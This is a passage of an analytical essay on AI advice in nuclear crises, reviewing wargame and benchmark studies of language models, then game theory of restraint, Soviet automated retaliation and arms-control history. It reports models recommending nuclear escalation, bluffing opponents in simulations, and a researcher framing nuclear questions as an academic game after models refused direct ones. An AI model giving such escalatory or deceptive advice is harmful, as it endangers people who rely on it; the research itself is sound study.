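In both studies, the models chose from a list of actions. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) instead let five models advise a president in their own words during a version of the same crisis. They collected 20 answers at a time and scored how much each pair differed in meaning. Each model gave substantively different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. For most models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could cause even more variation than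 repeating it.

### Three models in 21 crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The findings had not been peer reviewed when news outlets reported them in February, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

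The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more and better nuclear weapons, and the other has a much larger army. The seven scenarios included a race for rare minerals, a test of an alliance and a plot to overthrow the government.

In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and separately chose the action it would take, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. A strike on a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon, one meant for use on or near the battlefield, had a value of 450.

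The game also included accidents. Whenever a side chose an action at the nuclear level, even a verbal warning, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the software would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident.

Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model chose, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

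GPT-5.2 was much more likely to reach the level of nuclear use when a game had a deadline. It did so in one of six open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight games with a deadline. In one game, whichever side held more territory after turn 15 would win all the minerals. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, chose a limited nuclear strike because it reasoned that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", and won.

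The effect of the deadline is less certain than these figures suggest, because Payne did not add deadlines to otherwise identical scenarios. The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming descriptions, one of which warned of an imminent nuclear attack and told the models that success required "decisive nuclear action". The scenario about a race for minerals is better evidence, because its description does not mention nuclear weapons, but GPT-5.2 played it only twice.

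The models' actions reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately on the fourth turn of the scenario about an imminent attack. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated the action it had chosen. In one game it had chosen a final warning, and in the other a series of tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The jump from those strikes to all-out war was the largest the rule allowed. Claude often threatened to destroy cities but never chose to do it.

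Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The models were prompted to consider telling the opponent that an escalation had been unintended, but none did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. People have sometimes handled accidents better, for example when American officials have telephoned a rival to explain a mistake, but the game offered no private channel for such a call.

### What the "95 per cent" refers to

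News reports of the study often gave a figure of 95 per cent, but they differed on what it measured. The headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies it to nuclear signalling, which includes warnings and alerts. Payne, quoted in the same release, applies it to tactical nuclear use, as does Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026). Panda and Reddie (2026) write in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that at least one side signalled in 95 per cent of games, but the study's own figure for this is 100 per cent.

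The paper reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, and that 95 per cent of games "saw tactical nuclear use". Each figure would mean 20 of the 21 games, and both can be true. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself. The percentages for each model imply that 41 of the 42 sides signalled and that 32 reached the level of tactical use. Those 32 could easily be spread over 20 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond a warning.

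However, "use" is probably too strong a word for the second figure. The count appears to include every action with a value of 450 or more, and two of those, at 850 and 950, are threats to attack cities. Claude's most extreme action in a game was usually one of these threats. The count also includes actions whose value the accident rule had raised. Models may therefore have deliberately fired nuclear weapons in fewer than 20 games.

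### How the rules rewarded escalation

After each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession while its opponent attacked would therefore lose territory quickly.

Another rule made using a nuclear weapon more attractive. A threat to destroy cities counted as 350, the same as a lesser nuclear threat, until one side had used a nuclear weapon, and as 850 after that. Before any nuclear use, if one side launched a major conventional offensive, worth 80, and its opponent threatened cities, the gap between the two moves was 270. If the opponent used a tactical nuclear weapon instead, the gap was 370, and a later threat against cities would raise it to 770 if the other side launched another such offensive. The models were not shown these values, but they were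 shown who had gained territory after each turn and could learn from that.

The rules reduced both sides' forces after nuclear strikes, but Payne describes no penalty for civilian deaths. The scenarios also added pressure to escalate. In the alliance test, the models were told that backing down would look weak and cost them allies. In the plot against the government, they were told that the nuclear taboo "exists for good reason" but that they had to consider all options. A person given the same rules and instructions might also refuse to make concessions.

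The rules cannot explain the differences between the models as easily, because all three played under the same rules and took both roles. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in the alliance scenario, neither side went beyond a nuclear warning in 40 turns. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, the game escalated to a threat against cities and ended after 16 turns. These differences are the better evidence in the study that models have tendencies of their own, though they come from a handful of games.

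### One question at a time

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tests what models recommend in 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations, with no opponent and no score. Of these scenarios, 76 are about escalation in a crisis. The rest are about whether to join an arms control agreement, how strongly to oppose another state's nuclear programme, or whether to acquire nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues put real states in the decision-maker's role and added sentences that raised the stakes, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

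In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The scenarios had no correct answer. The share of responses recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these responses recommended a threat rather than use. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's recommendations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

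The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when asked a particular question, and five officers each ask it once, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them receives that recommendation (1 − 0.8⁵). None of them will know how unusual the answer was.

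A model's recommendations can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended no escalation most often, in 58 per cent of responses, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent.

The answers depended heavily on which country the model was advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. But if a model exaggerated North Korea's readiness to make nuclear threats, a planning staff that used it to predict the country's behaviour might prepare for a greater danger than it faced.

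Telling the models that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible had less effect. It increased the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. This may be partly because the models had only two options, to cooperate or not. In a small sample of prompts, the researchers let models reject the options, and all 14 arms control responses that did so proposed cooperation with conditions. Every model advised against acquiring nuclear weapons at least 99 per cent of the time.

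### The same question in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a prompt changes the advice models give. Nine models advised an invented country, Alpha, in the last round of a ten-round contest over a resource. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its rival did not, so launching them guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent varied whether Alpha was losing, level or already winning, and ran each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

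The table shows how often four of the models recommended a launch, first in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | Alpha is losing | The sides are level | Alpha is winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

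Using Japanese instead of English reduced launch recommendations most in models that were already less likely to recommend a launch in English. GPT-5.2 and four other models recommended a launch in most runs in every language. Changing the language could also make launch recommendations more common. When Alpha was winning, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a launch in 53 per cent of runs in English and 100 per cent in both French and Portuguese.

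Claude Opus 4.6 had translated the prompts, so the Japanese version might have differed subtly. A second experiment largely rules this out as the full explanation. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the scenario in which Alpha is winning and told it which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it recommended a launch 93 per cent of the time when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80 and 7 per cent.

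The same model recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs on the English prompt when it was given no instruction about reasoning. Telling it to write out its analysis in English raised this to 93 per cent, a bigger change than most language switches produced.

Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on the victims of the atomic bombings, and that models learn this emphasis from their training text. Sonnet's Japanese answers mentioned moral costs and civilian lives more often than its English ones. In English, Sonnet recommended a launch in 1 of the 13 runs that used such language and 11 of the 17 that did not. But a model produces its reasoning and its decision together, so this difference cannot show that the moral language caused the restraint. Only one of 8,646 pieces of reasoning mentioned Hiroshima.

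The prompt's framing may also help explain the high launch rates. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A model that recommends a launch in a game with no retaliation or victims might not recommend one to a real government.

### Why the results differ so much

Differences between models cannot explain the gap between Payne's results and the benchmark's, because some of the same models, or closely related ones, appear in more than one study.

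| Model | Payne: games reaching the level of nuclear use | Jensen and colleagues: answers recommending nuclear use | Touchent: answers recommending a launch, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | Under 2% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet (versions 4, 4.5 and 4.6) | 86% | 0% | 40–97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | Not tested | 79–93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not tested | 1.9% | 53–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Not tested | Under 2% | 83–100% |

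Part of the gap between 95 per cent and 2 per cent arises because Payne's study counts games and the other counts individual answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model chose nuclear use 2 per cent of the time on each turn, independently, it would do so at least once in 28 per cent of such games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The rate would have to be about 9 per cent per turn to match Payne's games, in which 32 of 42 sides reached that level. The real rate varied within each game, but the calculation shows that the two studies' results are closer than the percentages make them look.

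The goals researchers gave the models probably explain much of the remaining difference. Payne's models were trying to beat an opponent under rules that rewarded escalation, and Touchent's prompt set victory as the goal. In the benchmark, models had to make a recommendation and got no reward for winning. Accidents also escalated some of Payne's games, and an opponent could mistake an accident for a deliberate move and respond to it.

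Finally, the benchmark used real countries. In a sample of answers that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. An invented country has no such policy for a model to draw on. Nobody has yet rerun any of these studies with only one of these features changed, so how much each contributes is unknown.

The benchmark is closer to how a planning staff might use a model, since planners compare lists of options. But a real crisis, like Payne's game, involves a rival who responds, and advice that looks moderate at each step could still lead to war, so a low rate in single answers is only partly reassuring.

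### Whether users choose these tendencies

Singer objected that experiments in which language models play national leaders test something no government will allow. Payne agrees that governments will not hand over control of nuclear weapons to models, but Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes him as saying that models are already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists". Much of Singer's objection does not apply to the benchmark and the Japanese study, because their models only give advice.

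Of the three meanings of "no agency", these studies bear most directly on the claim that machines do only what their users chose, and they count against it as a literal claim about language models. Given the same English prompt in Touchent's scenario where Alpha is already winning, Opus 4.6 recommended a launch in none of its runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 40 per cent and GPT-5.2 in all of them. A defence ministry that picked one of these models for its price or security features might get a more aggressive adviser without intending to.

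Supporters of the political-choice view can point to the table above. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from under 2 per cent to 100 per cent depending on the task people gave it, so human decisions about the task seem to matter more than the model. Supporters could add that officials can test several models, choose a cautious one and write careful instructions.

This reply is right about large choices, such as telling a model to win at any cost, but it works less well for details that no user would recognise as nuclear policy. An official might tell a model to reason in English so that colleagues can check its work, and has no reason to expect that this could more than double the rate at which it recommends a launch. Officials also don't choose which of five contradictory answers the model gives them. The premise still holds in a narrower form, which is that officials are responsible for finding out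 how a model behaves before they rely on it.

Developers have already released successors to most of the models in these studies, and a result for one model is weak evidence about the next. Touchent's study includes newer versions than Payne's, and the newer versions were not uniformly more restrained. Even Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which come from the same company and generation, differed by 93 percentage points when the two sides were level.

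The studies also leave out the person who receives the advice. A model's recommendations raise nuclear risk only if they change what people decide. In a crisis, automation bias might be stronger than it was among the West Point cadets, because the advice is harder to check. But it might be weaker, because most people know that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe and would want very good reasons to start one.

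### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Neither study has a human baseline, so the simplest missing experiment is to have people play Payne's game and answer the benchmark's questions. If experienced officials also escalated to nuclear use in most games, the rules would be the likely cause. If they made concessions that the models never made, the case that models have dangerous tendencies would be much stronger. Researchers could also rerun Payne's game with the same models but without accidents or the reward for escalating. Any model that still escalated more than the others would have a tendency that the rules did not create.

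Researchers could test whether such tendencies affect decisions by giving officials a simulated crisis. They would randomly assign each official to work with a model that was aggressive in earlier tests, a restrained model, or human staff only. All the officials would receive the same intelligence and instructions. If the two groups with models made similar decisions, that would be good evidence that people filter out what their software adds, which would support the political-choice view. If the group with the aggressive model made more nuclear threats, the model's tendency would have changed the outcome even though none of the officials had chosen it.

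An experiment would need about 200 people per group to detect a rise in nuclear threats from 10 to 20 per cent with reasonable reliability. Nuclear use is much rarer, and detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent would take about 2,300 people per group. Few governments could spare that many officials, so such experiments can probably measure how AI advice affects nuclear threats but not decisions to use a nuclear weapon.

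## Whether governments can refuse a technology their rivals may adopt

The political-choice view assumes that a government can refuse a technology. But a government may fear that a rival will adopt it anyway and gain a dangerous advantage. If that fear is justified, refusing may be too risky to be a real option.

### How a small change in the stakes can end restraint

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do, can show when restraint is possible. Suppose governments A and B must each decide whether to adopt a new nuclear technology without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented scores for each outcome, with A's score first. Higher scores are better.

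| | B refrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A adopts | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A should refrain if it is sure that B will refrain, because 4 is better than 3, and adopt if it is sure that B will adopt, because 2 is better than 0. Let q be the probability that B refrains, as A sees it. Refraining gives A an average score of 4q, and adopting gives 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Refraining is better if q is above two thirds, so restraint can last if each government has that much confidence that the other will refrain.

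Now raise the score of a government that adopts alone from 3 to 5.

| | B refrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A adopts | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by adopting the technology, whether or not B does. B reasons the same way, so both adopt and each scores 2, although each would score 4 if neither adopted. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't help, because a government would gain by adopting even if it were certain its rival would not.

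Restraint becomes fragile before the lone adopter's score reaches 4. At 3.5, each government needs to be 80 per cent confident that the other will also hold back, and at 3.9 it needs to be about 95 per cent confident.

Governments can also make restraint easier. The score of 0 assumes that a government without the technology is badly exposed. If secure second-strike forces raised that score to 1, the confidence needed in the first table would fall from 67 to 50 per cent.

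How long a lead lasts also matters. Suppose the scores in the second table are for one year, and the rivalry lasts ten. Mutual restraint gives each side a total of 40. A government that adopts alone scores 5 a year until its rival copies it, and 2 a year after that. If its lead lasts k years, its total is 5k + 2(10 − k), or 20 + 3k, which exceeds 40 only if the lead lasts at least seven years. Rivals who can quickly detect and copy each other's weapons may therefore hold back even when they would benefit from a lasting lead.

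Which table fits a real technology depends largely on what a government would gain by adopting it alone. Researchers have looked for evidence about this gain for automated nuclear launch and for cyberattacks on nuclear command systems (NC3).

### What a government might gain from an automated threat

Once switched on, an automated launch system could fire nuclear weapons without any further human decision. A government might want one to make its threats believable. A threat of nuclear attack on another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite retaliation. Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who hands the launch decision to a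 computer similarly gives up the ability to back down.

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea on people in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries "at the first sign" that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

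The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the British public. Those who read about the automated threat rated the chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crossed Putin's line an average of 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the human threat (p < 0.001). In the automated-threat group, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent in the other group. The automated-threat group also thought accidental nuclear use more likely, by over 13 points.

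The second survey, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out the statements that Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order, with the second survey's wording. They were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated (p ≈ 0.02). But they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at around 39 per cent in both cases.

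If the test was two-sided, a p-value of 0.02 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 17 points for the MPs. Their nine-point estimate represents only about ten people. The first survey's estimate of 12.3 points is firmer, with an interval no wider than about 5 to 20.

An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), also compares both threats with a vaguer warning in which Putin did not explicitly threaten to use nuclear weapons.

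| MPs' average answers | Vague warning | Explicit threat, human decision | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | No figure | 26.3% | 28.2% |

How much automation adds to the threat's effect depends on the measure. On the seven-point scale, the automated threat raised opposition by 0.56 compared with the vague warning, and the explicit human threat raised it by 0.39, so automation accounts for about a third of the effect. It accounts for about two thirds of the drop in the share of MPs who supported crossing the line. The automated threat cut that share by 13.3 points, nine points more than the human threat did.

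Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why MPs were more willing to back down from the automated threat even though they did not find it more believable. The MPs may have been less sure of their own estimates, because nobody can bargain with a computer, and may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

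In a real crisis, Russia would have to convince Britain that the system existed. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that this would be difficult, because a government would be very unlikely to share the system's source code and would have an incentive to bluff. They think the claim would be more believable from a leader who was losing a war or who distrusted his own generals. If a bluff can work, a government may gain the advantage without building the system, but the bluff could also frighten a rival into building a real one.

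These results suggest that a government could gain something by adopting an automated launch system unilaterally, but not that the gain would exceed the value of mutual restraint. The surveys measured how the targets of the threat said they would respond, not how much risk of accidental nuclear war Russian leaders would accept for a modest shift in British opinion. Leaders also value personal control, as Singer argued, and an automated system would take some of it away.

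### Whether shared danger restrains both sides

For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran wargames with 580 players in 115 teams between 2018 and 2020. The players included naval officers, nuclear weapons specialists, diplomats and students. Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented country in a dispute with an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour incited an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

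Every team faced the same events. The researchers randomly assigned whether a team had a cyber weapon that would probably stop its neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, and whether the neighbour had such a weapon to use against the team.

| | Only the team had the cyber weapon | Both sides had it | Only the neighbour had it | Neither had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
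| Used the cyber weapon, first crisis | 45% | About half that share | – | – |
| Used the cyber weapon, second crisis | 82% | 92% | – | – |
| Used nuclear weapons, second crisis | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

In the first crisis, teams were about half as likely to use the cyber weapon if the neighbour could do the same to them. This resembles the first payoff table, in which each side can safely hold back if it expects the other to do so. In the second crisis, nearly every team in the same position attacked. Some said they needed to disable the neighbour's NC3 before the neighbour used its nuclear weapons. Restraint that holds in peacetime or a mild crisis may therefore fail in a severe one.

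About eight teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had the cyber weapon. If the weapon had made no difference, the chance of this would be only about 0.4 per cent, so it is unlikely to be luck. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent, however, could easily be luck. The researchers attribute the effect to overconfidence. Teams that thought they could disable the neighbour's nuclear forces planned more aggressive attacks, often adding air strikes to the cyberattack. In the second crisis, more than 30 per cent of the teams without a cyber weapon included one in their plans anyway.

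Vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons. In the first crisis, about 60 per cent of players whose teams faced the cyber weapon without having one said that their vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear use. But the researchers report that many vulnerable teams gave launch authority to lower commanders or automated their retaliation. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour attacked only the team's nuclear command, control and communications systems, and planned to tell the neighbour so. One side's cyber weapon can give the other side a reason to adopt automated launch.

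The games probably overstate the danger from real cyber weapons. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made theirs very powerful, and they note that such a weapon is unlikely unless the target has a highly centralised NC3 with few backups. Each team also made only one set of decisions in each crisis and faced no live opponent. Finally, the teams did not choose whether to have the weapon, so the games show more about the temptation to use one than about whether a government would build it.

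### How the Soviet Union partly automated retaliation

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, because its leaders feared a decapitation strike, an attack that would kill them or cut their communications before they could order retaliation. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes how the system worked, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it:

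1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a message to a special radio station. The message contains part of the code that unlocks the missiles, and it allows the station to act by itself.
2. Equipment at the station checks whether it has lost contact with the general staff and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
3. If both have happened, the equipment puts together a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to sites up to 600 miles away.
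4. Rockets at those sites launch automatically and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order.
5. Intercontinental missiles receive the order and fire, without any action by their crews.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked a test in which a rocket relayed a launch order from space. A missile in Kazakhstan then flew to a test range in Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast.

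Accounts differ on how much people had to decide. In Blair's account, a small team at the radio station carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the system passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which summarises a *Wired* article, adds that this official might have been a junior officer, who could still choose whether to launch. The difference matters because only an officer who can refuse to launch could catch an error as Petrov did.

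A 2009 Daily Kos blog post says that three or four duty officers had to confirm, using a checklist, that someone had switched the system on, that they had lost contact with the leadership, and that seismic and other sensors showed nuclear explosions. It also says that Soviet officials planned a version without these officers but rejected it as too risky. A blog post is weak evidence, but if this one is right, a government that greatly feared a first strike refused full automation without any treaty requiring it to.

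Former insiders also dispute that Perimeter was a doomsday machine. Two of them, cited in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, said its purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait out an unclear warning instead of launching before the first warheads landed. In the earlier calculation of mistaken launches, this would reduce L, the chance that policy permits launch on warning.

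This is a reasonable argument, and Perimeter's conditions offered some protection, because a false radar track alone could not meet them. But a single nuclear explosion near Moscow, whether an accident or a limited attack, might have met both conditions at once by shaking the sensors and cutting the links to the general staff. The system could then have responded to one explosion with a massive launch.

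Perimeter's secrecy fits the claim that it was meant partly to reassure Soviet leaders, since a threat cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the former CIA director James Woolsey seemed unaware of the system when a journalist mentioned it years later. Perimeter may still be in service in some form. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that Putin urged officials in November 2020 to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, but there is no public evidence that Perimeter now uses AI.

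### Why the United States did not build its own Dead Hand

American planners feared decapitation too. Secret studies concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill American leaders and destroy the means of sending launch orders, according to Blair (2014). Successive presidents responded by allowing some generals and admirals to order a nuclear launch under certain conditions, which Blair's 1993 article gives as loss of contact with the national leadership and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. The United States also kept a command aircraft in the air at all times from 1961 to 1990. Delegating launch authority in this way conflicted with the Soviet Union's highly centralised political system, so Soviet leaders turned to automation instead.

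This partly supports the political-choice view. Two governments with the same fear chose different systems, and politics helps explain why. But although they could choose how to respond, neither felt able to ignore the problem, and both accepted arrangements that allowed a launch without a new order from the top leader.

The United States' decision not to copy Perimeter during the Cold War is weak evidence of restraint, because it is unclear when American officials understood what the system did. The years since 1993 are better evidence, because Blair's article had made Perimeter public by then.

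The payoff tables may also be a poor fit for automated launch. They are based on the assumption that a government protects itself by matching its rival. This is often true of missiles, but a second automatic launch system adds another way for an accident to start a war and does not cancel the first. Suppose that in the first table a government that refrains while its rival adopts scores 3 instead of 0. Refraining then scores 4 if the rival refrains and 3 if it adopts, compared with 3 and 2 for adopting. With these scores, the government should refrain whatever its rival does, so it does not need to trust its rival.

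In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", arguing that it could no longer safely refuse the technology. They warned that new weapons such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave so little time to respond that an attack could destroy the American command system before the president gave an order. They argued that an automated system would guarantee retaliation and so deter the attack.

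Few specialists agree. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who are otherwise fairly optimistic about AI in nuclear forces, insist that people must remain responsible for any decision to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a country can reduce the danger of decapitation by strengthening its second-strike forces, without accepting the risks of malfunction and hacking. More communications links and command aircraft would also reduce that danger.

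Lowther and McGiffin have identified a real weakness, but how well their solution would work depends on what triggers the system. If it waits for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, it is safer but does nothing to protect missiles in silos. If it launches before the enemy's warheads land, it can save those missiles, but it has to act on the same kind of warning that was false in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

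### Multiple warheads and the treaty on missile defence

Multiple-warhead missiles are the standard example of a failure of restraint. Each missile carries several warheads and can send them to different targets. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo reliably. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would need 2,000 missiles but has only 1,000. With three warheads per missile, the attacker needs only 667 and keeps 333 in reserve. Whichever side fires first therefore gains a large advantage, even though the two forces are equal.

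Critics in the United States warned that the Soviet Union would copy the technology and endanger American silos. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to stop deploying strategic nuclear weapons. The United States nevertheless began deploying the three-warhead Minuteman III that year, partly to ensure its missiles could overwhelm Soviet defences.

Negotiators failed to agree on a ban on multiple-warhead missiles. Washington wanted inspections because satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile. Moscow rejected inspections, and its own proposal would have let testing continue, allowing the Soviet Union to catch up. The Soviet Union deployed its own multiple-warhead missiles from the mid-1970s. Henry Kissinger, who had been President Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about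 the consequences of such missiles.

The American lead lasted about five years. In the ten-year calculation above, a five-year lead is worth 35, less than the 40 from mutual restraint. Those scores are invented, but they illustrate how a government can lose by adopting a weapon that its rival will soon copy. The case is also weaker evidence than it first appears that rivalry forces adoption, because the United States moved first, in response to Soviet defences that might have grown but remained small.

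The United States later reversed part of this decision. By 2014 it had reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each, although Russia still had land-based missiles with several. The United States could do this at little risk because its submarines gave it a secure second-strike force.

Missile defence can also make a first strike more tempting, but in this case the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed in 1972, allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors per site. Two years later they cut this to one site each, and the treaty lasted until 2002.

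Restraint was easier with missile defences because a country that built them alone had little to gain. Adding warheads was cheaper than adding interceptors, so a rival could overwhelm any new defence. Cheating was also hard to hide, since a national defence would have needed huge radars that took years to build. In the 1980s American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's rules on location. Moscow eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

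The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, citing the danger of missiles from countries such as North Korea. The two-country bargain no longer covered the threats that mattered most to the United States, although Russia had not built a nationwide defence. A day later, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty not yet in force that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Russia has since developed several unusual nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, which Schwartz and Horowitz say were designed to get around missile defences. The US withdrawal was a political choice that made restraint in other weapons harder to sustain.

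### New pressures on restraint in 2026

New START, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. It also provided for inspections and data exchanges, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Without these, each government has to rely more on its own intelligence to judge what the other is doing. This makes it harder for either to be 67 per cent confident that its rival is holding back, the threshold in the first payoff table.

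Schwartz and Horowitz hold Russia mainly responsible for the treaty's end, but the dispute began earlier. According to The Moscow Times, Moscow offered in 2020 to extend the treaty for five years without conditions, while Washington wanted China to join the negotiations. Russia and the United States agreed on an extension the following year, without China.

China is on course to increase its arsenal from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. A third power makes restraint harder even if nobody becomes more hostile. Suppose a government loses out if either of two rivals adopts a new weapon. To be 67 per cent confident that both will refrain, it must be about 82 per cent confident that each will, because 0.82 × 0.82 is about 0.67.

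Plans for missile defence add to the pressure. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a shield for the whole United States, later named Golden Dome, which is to include interceptors in space. If China expected 30 of its warheads to survive an American attack and the shield could stop 80 per cent of them, only six would get through. China would need 150 surviving warheads to get 30 through. Even a less effective shield could prompt a build-up, because Chinese planners would have to allow for the possibility that it might work this well. But China began its current expansion before Trump's order, so Golden Dome cannot have been the original cause.

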